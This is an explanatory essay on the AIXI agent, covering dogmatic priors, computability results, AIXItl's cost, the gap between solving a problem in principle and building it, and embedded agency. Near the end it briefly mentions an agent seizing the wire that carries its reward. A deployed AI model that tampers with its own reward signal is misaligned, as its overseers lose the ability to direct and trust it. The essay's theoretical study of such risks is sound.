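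The earlier bound on Bayesian losses applies to the dataset as a whole. If the predictor first gave the true source a weight of 2^(−1000), its total excess loss is at most 1000 bits, or an average of at most a thousandth of a bit per sequence over a million sequences. Two predictors with different initial machines therefore both approach the best possible forecasts. But a bad enough machine can make the initial weight arbitrarily small, and so delay this for an arbitrarily long time. Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) note in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* that Bayesian predictions converge even if the future differs from the past, provided that the truth is among the hypotheses.

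Young's result concerns only prediction, and the dogmatic prior shows why it does not automatically extend to action. No amount of data from agents that followed π changes the two weights, so the data must include departures from π. A single record of an agent disobeying and still receiving a reward would eliminate the hell environment as defined above, but a version in which the punishment begins only after the last recorded cycle would fit the same record. Shared experience can therefore correct a particular bad prior and make the surviving ones more contrived, but no finite amount excludes them all.

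Another response is to make the agent explore even when exploration is not optimal under its prior. Tor Lattimore's 2013 agent BayesExp adds periods of exploration to Bayesian planning. Leike and Hutter report that it is weakly asymptotically optimal in every computable environment, regardless of the reference machine. A dogmatic prior cannot keep BayesExp following π forever, because the agent will eventually depart from π and observe the results.

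But if the hell environment is the true one, BayesExp will disobey, lose all future reward and still satisfy the standard, because no agent could do better from inside hell. Leike and Hutter make this criticism more generally, noting that an agent can achieve weak asymptotic optimality by walking into traps. They add that BayesExp has to take actions that it knows are very likely to be extremely costly or dangerous. Few people would want this guarantee for an agent that can do lasting damage.

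Restricting the hypotheses avoids this problem. If they are limited to ergodic Markov decision processes, a Bayesian agent whose horizon keeps growing eventually acts optimally under any prior that gives each hypothesis some weight. The restriction works because the designer has assumed in advance that no mistake is permanent, which rules out the hell environment, where the agent can never leave hell.

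AIXI may still behave well with natural reference machines. Legg and Hutter conceded in 2007 that changing the machine can alter the ranking of agents, but expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents if both machines are simple. Leike and Hutter call the machines in their proofs unnatural. They prove that bad machines exist, but do not determine whether any machine that a mathematician would choose for other reasons makes AIXI dogmatic.

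"Natural" is hard to define. Markus Müller tried in 2010 to derive a preferred weighting of universal machines from how easily they simulate one another, but found that the stable distribution this required does not exist. A simpler test would accept a machine only if short programs translate between it and some standard machine, which someone would still have to choose. This test excludes the indifference prior for a long-lived agent, because the translation in one direction takes m bits. The dogmatic prior is harder to exclude. With a threshold of 0.01, its machine can run the standard machine's programs with only about seven extra bits. Translating in the other direction requires descriptions of the standard machine, the threshold and the policy, which are short if the policy is as simple as "always go Left". A limit on translation length that admits ordinary programming languages would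 probably admit this machine too.

Young shows that mixing universal machines with arbitrary positive weights produces exactly the same class of priors as Solomonoff's construction, good and bad ones alike. So if some group of priors is better for learning, its definition must restrict the weights, because including every universal machine is not enough.

### AIXI and trained models

The prior also matters when comparing AIXI with current AI. An AIXI that has just started knows no English or chess, so a trained language model would do better at both. Genewein and colleagues point out that this comparison is unfair because AIXI is a learning algorithm. It should be compared with a model's architecture and training procedure together, by the reward each collects over a whole lifetime of learning. A trained model should be compared with an AIXI that has already seen the same training data.

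Even then, they say, a specialised method such as a large neural network may do better on a particular set of benchmarks. As the set approaches the full range of computable tasks, AIXI must eventually do better. This follows from its optimality on average, so it too holds only if the average uses the weights of AIXI's own reference machine. An AIXI with a dogmatic prior could read the whole training set and predict text very well, but it would keep following π if the text had no bearing on what happens to an agent that departs from π.

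Unlimited compute would not help this agent. On a hypercomputer, an imaginary machine that completes infinite computations, it would evaluate every program exactly and still follow π, because its calculation contains no error to remove. The hypercomputer also could not find a good reference machine by running AIXI on each one and comparing the scores. The Legg–Hutter score needs a reference machine too, and the AIXI built on that same machine gets the highest score. The prior is thus a separate input, which someone has to supply through data, assumptions about the world or the choice of machine. Genewein and colleagues suggest collecting as much data as possible from sources of interest and training an approximate universal predictor on it.

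## Why AIXI cannot be run, and what its computable versions would cost

The claim that AIXI needs infinite compute conflates three obstacles. Some tasks are incomputable, and for the hardest of these, no program can even eventually settle on the right answer by revising its earlier ones. Other tasks are computable but take more operations than the observable universe can have performed. Others are physically possible but cost more than anyone can afford.

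Larger budgets and faster hardware help only with tasks that are possible but too expensive. A better method can sometimes make a task feasible even if current methods would need more compute than the universe could provide. Genewein and colleagues point out that limits from complexity theory are often worst-case bounds, and that approximate solutions often do well with far less compute. If a task is incomputable, the only option is to change it, for example by accepting an action that is nearly as good as the best one.

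### Degrees of incomputability

Some incomputable problems are harder than others, and the halting problem is among the easier ones. A program can start with the answer "runs for ever", simulate the program it was given, and change its answer to "halts" if the simulation stops. It changes its answer at most once, and its final answer is always right. But while the answer is "runs for ever", there is no general way to tell whether it is final. A problem is limit-computable if a program can solve it like this, by eventually settling on the right answer.

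Simulation can't determine whether a program halts on every possible input. It can confirm one input after another, but there are infinitely many, and each may take arbitrarily long. No program, even one allowed to keep revising its answers, eventually settles on the correct answer in every case.

The arithmetical hierarchy sorts problems by this kind of difficulty. Level 1 contains the problems that ordinary programs can solve. Level 2 contains those that a program could solve with an oracle, an imaginary device that answers any question about whether an ordinary program halts. These are exactly the limit-computable problems. Level 3 requires a stronger oracle, which answers halting questions about programs that use the first oracle, and each further level adds another oracle in the same way. Deciding whether a program halts on every input is a level 3 problem.

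Forecasts from Solomonoff's universal prior are on level 2. To estimate M(x), a computer can run all programs side by side and add 2^(−length) for each one that prints x. The total only rises, and it approaches M(x). A forecast is the ratio of two such totals, so its estimate can rise or fall, but it still converges.

If no reward is negative, the expected reward of each of AIXI's actions is a similar ratio, and a program can approach it in the same way. But Leike and Hutter (2017) showed in *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and AIXI* that choosing the best action can be harder than estimating each action's expected reward.

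### Ties

The difficulty comes from exact ties. Suppose Left and Right are both worth exactly 0.5. A program's estimates of the two values approach 0.5, but one may always be slightly higher than the other, and which one is higher may keep changing forever. However precise the estimates become, the program cannot rule out a still smaller difference between the values.

Leike and Hutter built an environment that turns this difficulty into a proof. In simplified form, the agent's observations describe a program P, and a lottery then secretly draws a whole number i, with every number possible. The action Right always earns a reward of 1, while Left earns 1 if P halts on input i and 0 otherwise. If P halts on every input, the two actions are tied. If it fails to halt on even one, Left has a lower expected reward. The choice of an exactly optimal agent that goes Left in ties therefore reveals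 whether P halts on every input. That is a level 3 problem, so no program can settle on this agent's choice in every case.

An agent that only has to come within a small amount ε of the best possible value can ignore ties between actions. It can keep its current choice until its estimates put another action ahead by more than a fixed margin. Once the estimates have almost stopped moving, every switch brings a real gain, so the switching must end. If the margin is small enough that the losses over successive cycles total less than ε, the agent is ε-optimal and limit-computable. Leike and Hutter add that ε can shrink towards zero at any computable rate as the agent ages.

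Limit-computable agents may still be incomputable. Leike and Hutter prove that, for one specially built reference machine, every agent within 1/9 of optimal has to solve the halting problem. This machine assigns a large weight to an environment in which Left gives a reward of 1/2 in every later cycle, while Right gives 1 if a certain program halts and otherwise leads to a dead end. The wrong choice loses too much reward for an agent within 1/9 of optimal to make it.

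Exact AIXI is incomputable on every reference machine, and the proof is much like Putnam's argument against computable predictors. If AIXI were computable, some computable environment could simulate it, give a reward of 0 as long as the agent acts as AIXI would, and give 1 in every cycle after the first departure. This environment is on AIXI's list with some weight w. AIXI learns to predict the rewards of its own behaviour, so the reward it expects from continuing that behaviour falls towards 0. But departing is always worth at least w, because an environment that has predicted every percept correctly never loses weight. Departing therefore eventually has the higher expected reward, so AIXI must act differently from AIXI, which is a contradiction.

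Leike and Hutter state without qualification in the paper's abstract that AIXI is not limit-computable, but their theorems are narrower. The lottery is one particular environment, and they do not show that AIXI's own mixture contains infinitely many ties. If it contained only finitely many, a programmer could in principle write the right answers for those ties into the program, and the program's choices would settle everywhere else. For the original definition of AIXI, they leave open whether some reference machine produces infinitely many ties and whether some produces only finitely many.

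### Finite and infinite horizons

The level also depends on the horizon and on how the agent counts rewards. The next table gives the highest level each version can need. The first two rows come from *On the Computability of AIXI* (Leike and Hutter, 2015).

| Agent | Exactly optimal | Within ε of optimal |
|---|---|---|
| AIXI with a finite lifetime | 3 | 2 |
| AIXI with an infinite horizon, original definition | 4 | 3 |
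| AIXI with an infinite horizon, counting all rewards | 3 | 2 |
| An agent that knows its environment | 2 | 1 |

For any single lifetime m, the agent's entire behaviour is a finite list of responses that some program can print. The result for finite lifetimes is therefore about a program that takes m as input and must work for every m.

Hutter's original definition for an infinite horizon counts rewards only in futures that go on forever. Applying it requires knowing whether an environment program will keep printing percepts forever, which is as hard as knowing whether a program halts on every input. For some reference machines, even a nearly optimal version of this agent is not limit-computable.

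The definition can also lead to poor choices. Leike and Hutter describe an environment with two options. One gives a reward of 1, after which the environment ends. The other gives a tiny reward, after which the environment continues forever with no further reward. An agent that follows the original definition takes the tiny reward, because that definition assigns no value to a future that ends. If the agent instead counts every reward it receives, it takes the 1. This second definition is also easier to compute because, when no reward is negative, extending the horizon can never lower the expected total.

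Wyeth and Hutter, whose version of AIXI lets designers replace reward with other goals, also found that computability depends on how the agent treats programs that stop printing. The computability results are slightly better when the agent treats the probability these programs leave unassigned as complete ignorance about what comes next, rather than as a chance of death.

Nearly optimal AIXI is incomputable because it must weigh every program that might be the environment. Planning over a long future does not by itself make it incomputable, since a program can compute a nearly optimal plan for an agent in a known, computable environment that never ends (the last row of the table).

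In 2003, Hutter called AIXI "only asymptotically computable", meaning that some algorithm's outputs would converge to AIXI's action. Later results support this for nearly optimal versions that have a finite lifetime or count all rewards, but an exact tie between actions can prevent the outputs from settling. Leike and Hutter argue that an ideal agent must be limit-computable because otherwise it could not guide practical research. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* gives a limit-computable agent based on BayesExp that is still weakly asymptotically optimal.

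None of these agents could be used in practice, because nobody would know when to stop the calculation and act. Convergence is also extremely slow.

### How AIXItl works

A usable agent must choose each action by a deadline. The obvious approach is to keep AIXI's equation but consider only environment programs of at most l bits that run for at most t steps. Planning would still take an enormous amount of computation. With only two actions and two percepts, looking 100 cycles ahead means comparing 4^100, or about 1.6 × 10^60, futures for each of up to about 2^l programs. In chess, such an agent would be sure to outplay only opponents that search every line of play in a reasonable time, and those opponents play very badly.

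AIXItl, Hutter's computable variant, searches over programs for the agent instead. A short, fast program might play chess well without examining every line of play, and AIXItl could use it. But recognising a good program is difficult, because a program's expected reward under AIXI's mixture is itself incomputable.

Hutter requires each program to print an action and a claimed value in every cycle. The claimed value is an estimate of the reward that the program would collect on average, under AIXI's mixture, if it controlled the agent from then on. A program is valid if its claimed value never exceeds the true average, in any cycle and after any history.

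A program can be proved valid even though the true value is incomputable, because it can approach that value from below. If no reward is negative, the program can simulate some of the possible environments for a limited time and claim the weighted sum of the rewards it finds. This claim is never too high, because any rewards the program missed could only raise the sum. Longer simulations bring such claims as close as one likes to the best achievable value.

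AIXItl begins with a setup phase, which it carries out once:

1. It generates every string of l_P bits, where l_P is a limit on the length of proofs, and checks whether the string is a correct proof that some program is valid.
2. It keeps the programs that these proofs cover and discards any longer than l bits.
3. It adds a timer to each remaining program. If a program prints nothing within t steps, AIXItl records a claimed value of 0 and an arbitrary action.

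It then repeats three steps in every cycle:

4. It gives the history so far to every surviving program and runs each for up to t steps.
5. It takes the action printed by the program with the highest claimed value.
6. It receives the next percept and starts again at step 4.

Suppose three programs remain after the setup. In one cycle, the first prints Left with a claimed value of 40, the second prints Right with 55, and the third prints Left with 30. AIXItl goes Right because it compares only the claimed values, and it would do so even if the third program's plan were really worth 90.

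### What AIXItl guarantees

The guarantee covers every program that has at most l bits, uses at most t steps per cycle and has a proof of validity no longer than l_P bits. In every cycle, whatever the history, the highest claimed value available to AIXItl is at least as high as that of any such program. In his abstract, Hutter summarizes this by calling AIXItl "effectively more intelligent" than any other agent with the same limits on time and length, where "effectively" refers to a ranking by claimed value.

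This leaves out some good programs. A valid program may have no proof of its validity, or its shortest proof may be longer than l_P bits. Another program may choose excellent actions but be unable to compute a high estimate of its reward in time. Hutter doubts that a sufficiently complex program could produce good actions without anything like a justification for them. But he concedes that the program might not be able to turn that justification into a provable estimate of reward, at least within a reasonable time.

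AIXItl may also switch programs from one cycle to the next, so a program has to continue from situations that other programs created. Hutter compares this to taking over another player's chess game halfway through, which is usually very difficult, whereas replacing a player with a better one between games does no harm.

Switching also prevents the guarantee about claims from extending to rewards. For example, a program with a plan worth 10 might claim 10 in one cycle and only 1 in the next, since a valid claim can be arbitrarily low. AIXItl would then abandon the plan for any program that claims 2, and could end up with much less than 10. The theorem does not rule this out because it compares only claims made within the same cycle.

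### The cost in numbers

Setting up AIXItl takes about l_P² × 2^(l_P) operations, because there are 2^(l_P) strings to check and each check takes about l_P² steps. After that, each cycle takes about t × 2^l operations, because there are about 2^l programs to run and each may take t steps. AIXItl is a short program, and its length grows only with the logarithms of t, l and l_P.

Lloyd, in *Computational capacity of the universe*, estimated how much computation all the matter in the observable universe can have performed since the big bang. The estimate rests on a result in quantum mechanics, the Margolus–Levitin theorem, which says that a system with energy E can perform at most 2E/πħ elementary operations per second, where ħ is the reduced Planck constant. Splitting the energy among many processors makes each one slower and leaves the total unchanged. If the universe has density ρ and age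 T, and c is the speed of light, the matter within reach has an energy of roughly ρc² × (cT)³. Dividing by ħ gives the operations per second, and multiplying by T gives the total:

operations ≈ ρc⁵T⁴/ħ ≈ 10^120.

Lloyd ignores factors such as 2π, so this is an order of magnitude and not a sharp limit.

Since 2^400 is about 2.6 × 10^120, AIXItl with l = 400 would exceed Lloyd's estimate in its first cycle, even if each program ran for a single step. Four hundred bits can hold 50 characters of plain text. The excess at 400 bits is within the estimate's margin of error, but every ten extra bits multiply the number of steps by about a thousand. If each program ran for a million steps, AIXItl would exceed the estimate at about 380 bits.

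The next table assumes one step per program and leaves out the setup.

| Program length l | Operations per cycle | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| 60 bits | 1.2 × 10^18 | About a second on a machine that performs 10^18 operations per second |
| 80 bits | 1.2 × 10^24 | Two weeks on the same machine |
| 104 bits | 2.0 × 10^31 | Lloyd's upper estimate for all computers in history up to about 2001 |
| 400 bits | 2.6 × 10^120 | Lloyd's estimate for the observable universe |
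| 8,000,000 bits (1 megabyte) | about 10^2,408,240 | No physical comparison |

Memory could run out before operations do. AIXItl keeps each program's working memory from one cycle to the next so that the program doesn't have to start over. Lloyd estimates that the matter in the universe can store about 10^90 bits. If most programs passed the proof check and each stored a single bit, programs of 300 bits would use all of that storage.

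The proof search is likely to take even more computation. A proof about a program has to specify the program, so l_P is normally much larger than l. Hutter expects the setup to take more computation than running the agent for any reasonable number of cycles. With proofs of only 1,000 bits, or 125 bytes, the search would take about 10^307 operations.

Hutter uses encryption to show that the computing time an agent needs has little to do with how much it must learn. In the RSA system, the public key includes the product of two large prime numbers, and anyone who can recover the primes can read the encrypted messages. A very short program can do this by trying every possible factor, so AIXI would need little data to learn decryption, but the program is hopelessly slow. AIXItl could find the factors if its setup ran long enough, but that would take longer than any practical setup.

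For shorter programs, the obstacle is money. At 100 bits, the machine in the table would need about 40,000 years for one cycle, which is physically possible but unaffordable. Genewein and colleagues estimate that compute per dollar grows by a factor of about 1.5 a year and investment in hardware by about 2.5. Available compute would therefore grow by a factor of about 3.75 a year, which would add just under two bits each year to the length of the programs AIXItl could run. If that growth never slowed, going from 80 bits to 400 would take about 170 years.

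An ordinary AI workload gains much more from the same progress. Genewein and colleagues estimate that better hardware and algorithms together cut the compute cost of a fixed workload at least fourfold a year. At a fourfold annual reduction, a workload that costs $1 billion today would cost a little under $1,000 after ten years. A faster algorithm for one task would not help AIXItl in the same way, because AIXItl would still run all the other programs.

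Hutter writes that removing the factor of 2^l without giving up universality will almost certainly be very difficult. The factor comes from the search for a good program, and running that program takes at most t steps per cycle. If AIXItl selected the same program in every cycle, a builder who already had that program could run it alone and skip the search.

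## Solving a problem in principle and knowing how to build the solution

An unbounded solution is a fully specified procedure that would solve a problem given unlimited compute, while a bounded solution solves it on a computer that could exist. The mathematician Claude Shannon published an unbounded solution to chess in 1950, but no computer beat the reigning world champion in a match until IBM's Deep Blue did in 1997.

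### From Poe to Deep Blue

The comparison between chess and theories like AIXI comes from *A Semitechnical Introductory Dialogue on Solomonoff Induction*, by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2021). It begins with an essay that Edgar Allan Poe published in April 1836, reprinted in *April 1836 (Texts)* (Pollin, 1997), about a chess-playing automaton then on show in American cities. The automaton was a figure in Turkish dress seated at a large box, and Poe correctly concluded that a person was operating it.

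Part of Poe's case was that no machine could play chess. Poe accepted that Charles Babbage's calculating machine could print navigation tables without human help, because in arithmetic each step follows necessarily from the one before. In chess, no move follows necessarily from the last, and the opponent's free choices would disrupt any fixed sequence of motions. Poe thought this could be proved mathematically. Poe identified the real difficulty, which is the number of ways a game can branch, but did not see that a machine could follow the branches one after another.

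In his 1864 memoir, which Standard Ebooks publishes online, Babbage argues that an automaton could play any game of skill. If it can find the right move in any position, the opponent's freedom is no obstacle, because any move the opponent makes leads to another position where the automaton can find the right move. To find a move, the automaton would check whether it could win at once, then whether its opponent was about to win, and then look further ahead. Babbage also found a problem that doesn't come up in arguments like Poe's. When he sketched a machine for noughts and crosses, he realised that if two moves were equally good, it would try to make both, so it needed a rule for breaking ties, as AIXI does.

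Shannon (1950), in *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess*, described a procedure for finding the best move in any chess position. It lists every legal move, every reply, and every reply to that, to the end of each possible game. The list is finite because a game is drawn after 50 moves without a capture or a pawn move. Every line ends in a win, a loss or a draw, and working backwards from these results gives the best move. Shannon estimated about 30 legal moves in a typical position, which makes roughly 1,000 possibilities for each pair of moves and 10^120 for a game of 40 pairs. At a million lines a second, choosing the first move would take about 10^106 years. Shannon gave a looser lower bound of "over 10^90" years. The number of lines is of the same order as Lloyd's estimate of all the operations the observable universe can have performed.

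Most of Shannon's paper is about playing tolerably well with much less computation. The program looks a few moves ahead and then estimates who is winning, counting 9 points for a queen, 5 for a rook, 3 for a bishop or knight and 1 for a pawn, with small corrections for weak pawns and freedom of movement. The count is misleading in the middle of an exchange of queens, when one side is briefly a queen ahead, so the program should use it only in quiet positions.

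The exhaustive search uses none of these ideas. A perfect player has no use for points, because every position is won, drawn or lost, and any winning position is as good as mate in one. Shannon imagines two such players looking at the board for a moment, after which one resigns or they agree to a draw, because both already know the result.

The unbounded solution was therefore far from enough to build a strong player. Yudkowsky stresses that in the 47 years leading up to Deep Blue, researchers developed new ideas as well as faster hardware. One idea was alpha-beta pruning, which stops analyzing a move as soon as one reply shows it is no better than a move already examined. Others improved the estimates of who was winning.

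### Must builders understand the problem first?

Yudkowsky mainly argues that understanding a problem requires knowing how to solve it with unlimited computing power. Someone who doesn't know this is confused about what the work consists of, as Poe was. MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, concludes in an essay on its research strategy that a programmer who could not write the program for a computer the size of Jupiter is probably not ready to design a practical version.

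The claim is logically trivial, because a program that solves a problem on a real computer would also solve it on a larger one. Anyone who has a bounded solution therefore has an unbounded one too. The dispute is over whether people must be able to specify a solution before they can build it.

Specifying a problem can be hard. Hutter contrasts perfect chess, which unlimited compute would make trivial, with driving a car, which it would not. He groups chess with NP-complete problems, such as Sudoku on boards of any size, whose solutions are easy to check but apparently very slow to find. Surviving in the wild belongs with driving. The rules of chess determine which moves are legal and who has won, so an exhaustive search can test every line of play. Driving has no such rules for judging which of two routes through a crowded junction is better, so a search would have nothing to test. Hutter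 offers AIXI as a definition that also covers these cases by turning every task into the pursuit of reward, though someone still has to decide what earns the reward.

Engineers build systems that drive cars and hold conversations without an exact definition of doing either well. They collect examples, choose a score that roughly measures success, and let a training procedure adjust the numbers inside a neural network until the score improves. Nobody writes down the resulting method, and often nobody can explain it.

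Trained networks can play chess without looking ahead. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (2024), Google DeepMind researchers trained networks to imitate Stockfish 16, a program that searches. "Amortized" means that the compute-intensive search happens once, to produce the training data, instead of at every move. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) reports that the network has 270 million parameters and a rating of 2895 in fast online games, which is grandmaster level. The network is still weaker than Stockfish, and the researchers could not tell whether a larger one would close the gap. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) examines how BT4, a network from the open-source project Leela Chess Zero, chooses its moves. BT4 also reaches grandmaster level without search, and it already played well before this attempt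 to understand it.

These chess networks are imperfect counterexamples to Yudkowsky's claim, because their developers had the exact rules of the game and both networks learned from search. BT4 learned from games against itself in which a tree search helped choose the moves. The strongest chess programs still search during play. Conversation is a better counterexample, because developers had no rules for a good reply and no search program for a network to imitate. Evolution is better still, because it understood nothing and yet produced brains that can play chess.

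So builders can succeed without first specifying a solution, provided they have some usable test of success. But a design can pass a rough test in an unexpected way. MIRI describes a 2002 experiment in which Bird and Layzell used an evolutionary program to design a circuit that oscillates. One design did without the capacitors that human engineers rely on and instead used the tracks on the circuit board as a radio receiver, amplifying a signal from a nearby computer. It passed the test, but might have done nothing in another room. MIRI accepts that researchers have improved neural networks by trial and error without a theory of why they work. It argues for theory because it considers trial and error too risky for systems more capable than people. That argument is about safety and leaves open whether someone could build such systems that way.

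### An argument from AIXI

What AIXI implies about the knowledge needed to build a mind can be set out as an argument:

1. AIXI completely specifies an agent.
2. With unlimited compute, this agent would outperform people across a broad range of tasks.
3. Nobody can build a mind from the specification.
4. Therefore, the knowledge still missing is knowledge of efficient methods.

The first premise is true once someone has supplied the few inputs that the equation leaves open, such as the reference machine and the lifetime. Arbital's *AIXI*, an article on a website about AI theory, goes further than the second premise and claims that, to a first approximation, AIXI could solve every ordinary problem that any human or "intergalactic civilization" could solve. A dogmatic prior makes this false, and the second premise has other gaps, but it is plausible for an agent with a reasonable reference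 machine and a well-chosen reward.

In *Towards a Universal Theory of Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Probability* (2000), Hutter admits that he seems only to have moved the AI problem to a different level. But he insists that he has "reduced the AI problem to (mere) computational questions", and that this is a real result even though those questions are very hard. Developers have since built highly capable systems by training neural networks, not by running AIXI's equation.

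In mathematics too, specifying something exactly can fall well short of knowing it. In *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2011) takes the largest prime known at the time, p = 2^43,112,609 − 1, and defines p′ as the first prime larger than p. This picks out exactly one number, and a short program would eventually find it, because there is always a prime between any whole number above 1 and its double. Yet nobody would say that mathematicians know p′. Aaronson's explanation is that they have an efficient method for writing out the digits of p but not those of p′. A method is efficient in this sense if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size, such as the square. A method whose running time grows exponentially, perhaps doubling with each extra digit, soon becomes impractical.

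With enough time, a program could find AIXItl's best action, just as it could find p′. Exact AIXI is further from being buildable, because no ordinary program can find all its actions, however long it runs.

The conclusion also assumes that efficient methods exist. Aaronson shows that the existence of a program settles little by itself. Suppose that no conversation needs more than 10^20 bits to convince one person that another is conscious. A table could then list a suitable reply to every possible conversation up to that length. The table would be too large for the universe, but it would be finite, so a program that passes as human certainly exists. Anyone who thinks machines could never pass must argue that every such program is too large or too slow, or that nobody could find a good one. The mathematician Gil Kalai suggested to Aaronson that an efficient program might exist but take exponential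 resources to find.

Human brains are the best evidence against both worries. If ordinary computation can reproduce what a brain does with reasonable resources, then efficient methods exist, and evolution found one in about four billion years. But Aaronson warns that nobody can yet calculate from first principles whether that was a reasonable time or a lucky one.

Learning theory gives more direct support to the conclusion, because it separates a shortage of data from a shortage of methods. A theorem by Leslie Valiant, which Aaronson explains, covers a learner that has a finite list of hypotheses, one of them correct. It sees m random examples with their right answers, and future cases come from the same source. If

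m ≥ (1/ε) × ln(number of hypotheses / δ),

then with probability at least 1 − δ, every hypothesis that fits all the examples will be right in at least a fraction 1 − ε of future cases. For 2^500 hypotheses, an error rate of 1 per cent and a one-in-a-thousand risk of failure, about 35,000 examples are enough. The theorem gives no way to find a hypothesis that fits them. Testing all 2^500 would exceed Lloyd's estimate for the universe, so the learner could have all the data it needed and still be unable to use it.

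For some families of hypotheses, an efficient method of finding a hypothesis that fits the data could be used to break widely used encryption. If that encryption is secure, no single fast learner can replace AIXI's search in every environment. The efficient methods still to be found must then use regularities in real problems that encrypted data lacks.

### Does searching every program contain any insight?

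A critic might reply that AIXI's success on a hypercomputer has nothing to do with understanding minds. With unlimited compute, someone could simulate a young planet for four billion years and wait for intelligent animals to evolve, without any theory of intelligence. John Maxwell, a commenter on Yudkowsky's dialogue, makes a similar point about sorting a list. With unlimited compute, a program could try every possible order until it found the sorted one, though twenty items have about 2.4 × 10^18 orders. Merge sort, which sorts each half of the list separately and then combines them, needs fewer than 100 comparisons for twenty items, and nothing about trying every order suggests it.

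Another commenter answers that having the wasteful program is still much better than not understanding sorting well enough to write any program. To write it, the programmer must know exactly what makes a list sorted. AIXI contains the same kind of insight. Its equation defines what an agent should infer from its evidence and which action it should then prefer, which is why theorists have been able to prove limits on its losses and find priors that make it fail. The simulated planet does not define these things. Its operator would still have to find the intelligent animals, decide which were most intelligent, and get them to work on the operator's problem.

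The critic is right that AIXI contains very little insight into how a mind might work. That is consistent with the argument's conclusion that the missing knowledge is about methods, but it weakens the hope that AIXI brings anyone much closer to finding them. Similarly, trying every possible order of a list is a correct way to sort it, but a poor starting point for discovering merge sort.

Real evolution was also far more efficient than blind search. Aaronson compares blind search to waiting for a tornado to assemble an airliner in a junkyard, where the expected number of tornadoes needed grows exponentially with the number of parts. But in simulations, evolutionary processes often find good solutions in a number of steps that grows only polynomially. Evolution therefore used an efficient method that nobody had specified. Hutter specified a goal but gave no efficient way to reach it.

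### Finite and infinite searches

The commenter gjm, also replying to Yudkowsky, thinks the comparison with Shannon is misleading. Shannon's search is finite, while Solomonoff's sum runs over infinitely many programs. A hypercomputer, which Yudkowsky describes as an ideal machine that completes any finite computation at once, could play perfect chess but could not run exact AIXI. Shannon also described a weaker method that real machines could run. Someone who doubts that reasoning can be mechanised can still object that no possible technology could carry out Solomonoff's procedure.

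gjm divides the path to a working method into stages. It begins with no idea at all. Next comes a method that needs infinite compute, then one that needs a finite but unimaginable amount, then one that would need the whole universe as a computer, then one that needs several orders of magnitude more than we have, and finally one that runs on realistic resources. Each step may take a comparable advance in understanding. On this count, Solomonoff completed one step of five.

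Limiting the programs' length and running time would make the search finite. gjm agrees with this, and AIXItl uses similar limits. But gjm adds that any version large enough to be useful would still exhaust the universe's resources. Shannon's full search would too, so this alone does not separate the two cases.

Shannon's chess program and AIXI differ much more when compute is limited. A chess program that looks two moves ahead and counts the pieces can beat some beginners, as gjm points out, and the same program plays better on faster hardware because it can look further ahead. AIXItl would have to choose among programs of at most 60 bits, or about seven characters of text, for a very large computer to finish in about a second. Shannon's paper therefore gave engineers something they could improve year by year, but AIXI's equation did not. gjm's objection to the analogy succeeds, and we shouldn't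 expect AIXI to lead to a working machine as quickly as Shannon's paper did. The argument from the premises does not depend on the analogy, because it needs only a specification that nobody can turn into a working mind, whether the compute required is finite or infinite.

### An agent with nothing left to work out

AIXI starts out ignorant of its environment, but it always knows what follows from a hypothesis. Its equation uses the output of every program as though it had already been computed. Philosophers call an agent logically omniscient if it knows every logical consequence of what it knows. Aaronson points out that most formal theories of knowledge treat agents as logically omniscient, although no real person is. People can know the rules of chess without knowing whether White can force a win. If so much of knowledge has to be worked out, an agent that never has to work anything out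 may be a poor model of knowledge, or no model of it at all.

Aaronson takes an example from the philosopher Robert Stalnaker. Many people can confirm that 43 × 37 = 1591, but few can quickly find the prime factors of 1591. Both answers contain the same fact, so a theory that treats knowledge as a list of true sentences cannot explain the difference. Aaronson proposes to treat much of knowledge as knowing how, which means having a method that answers a whole family of questions in a reasonable time. People have a fast method for multiplying but none for factoring. It also matters whether they recognize that a question belongs to an easy family. Someone who notices that 432,150 ends in 0 can tell at once that it is not prime.

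Aaronson admits that this account depends on how running time grows with the size of a problem, while ordinary chess has only one size. He supposes that perfect play might take around 10^60 steps, but that number is fixed, so the theory cannot strictly explain why a rational person who knows the rules does not play perfectly. He thinks complexity theory has not come close to solving the problem of logical omniscience.

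A defender of AIXI can answer that Hutter never offered a theory of human knowledge. His equation sets a standard for learning from evidence and acting on it, and he deliberately ignored limits on computation so that only uncertainty about the world remains. This choice supports the distinction between solving a problem in principle and knowing how to build the solution. On Aaronson's account, an efficient method is itself a piece of knowledge, perhaps the most important kind, and AIXI omits it.

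The objection still limits the first premise. AIXI specifies an ideal agent with unlimited compute. A good agent with limited compute has to choose which possibilities to examine, when to stop and act, and which rough estimates to trust, so it is more than a slower copy of AIXI. AIXI never faces these choices, so its equation gives no guidance on them. The efficient methods that builders lack must therefore include ways to decide what not to calculate. In chess, Shannon had to add such decisions by hand, including the rule about which positions were quiet enough to evaluate.

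## What AIXI leaves unspecified even with unlimited compute

The argument from AIXI assumes that unlimited compute would turn Hutter's equation into an agent that outperforms people. That is doubtful in our world, even with a good reference machine, because a computer running AIXI would be a physical object. The equation doesn't account for the possibility that things could fall on the computer, that other agents could predict it, or that it might get hold of the wire that carries its reward.

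### An agent outside its world

AIXI and its environment exchange only actions and percepts. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, compare AIXI to a person playing a video game, who presses buttons and watches the screen but does not expect the game to change the player. An embedded agent is part of the world it acts on, so the world can change or destroy it. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey by Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant, explains that such an agent needs a model of the world that fits inside the world, and has to reason about itself as a physical system whose parts can change or work against each other.

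*The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) uses Conway's Game of Life as an example of a world that can contain an agent. The game is an infinite grid of black and white cells that all change colour by the same rule, based only on each cell and its eight neighbours. This rule is enough to run any program, so a patch of cells can be an agent, but the size of the patch limits what the agent can remember and compute. No finite patch could run AIXI. A world containing AIXI would have to contain a hypercomputer, and no ordinary program can simulate such a world. AIXI's hypotheses are all ordinary programs, so none of them describes a world with AIXI in it.

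An agent that simulates every environment program for at most t steps still cannot represent itself in any of them, because running all those simulations takes it far more than t steps.

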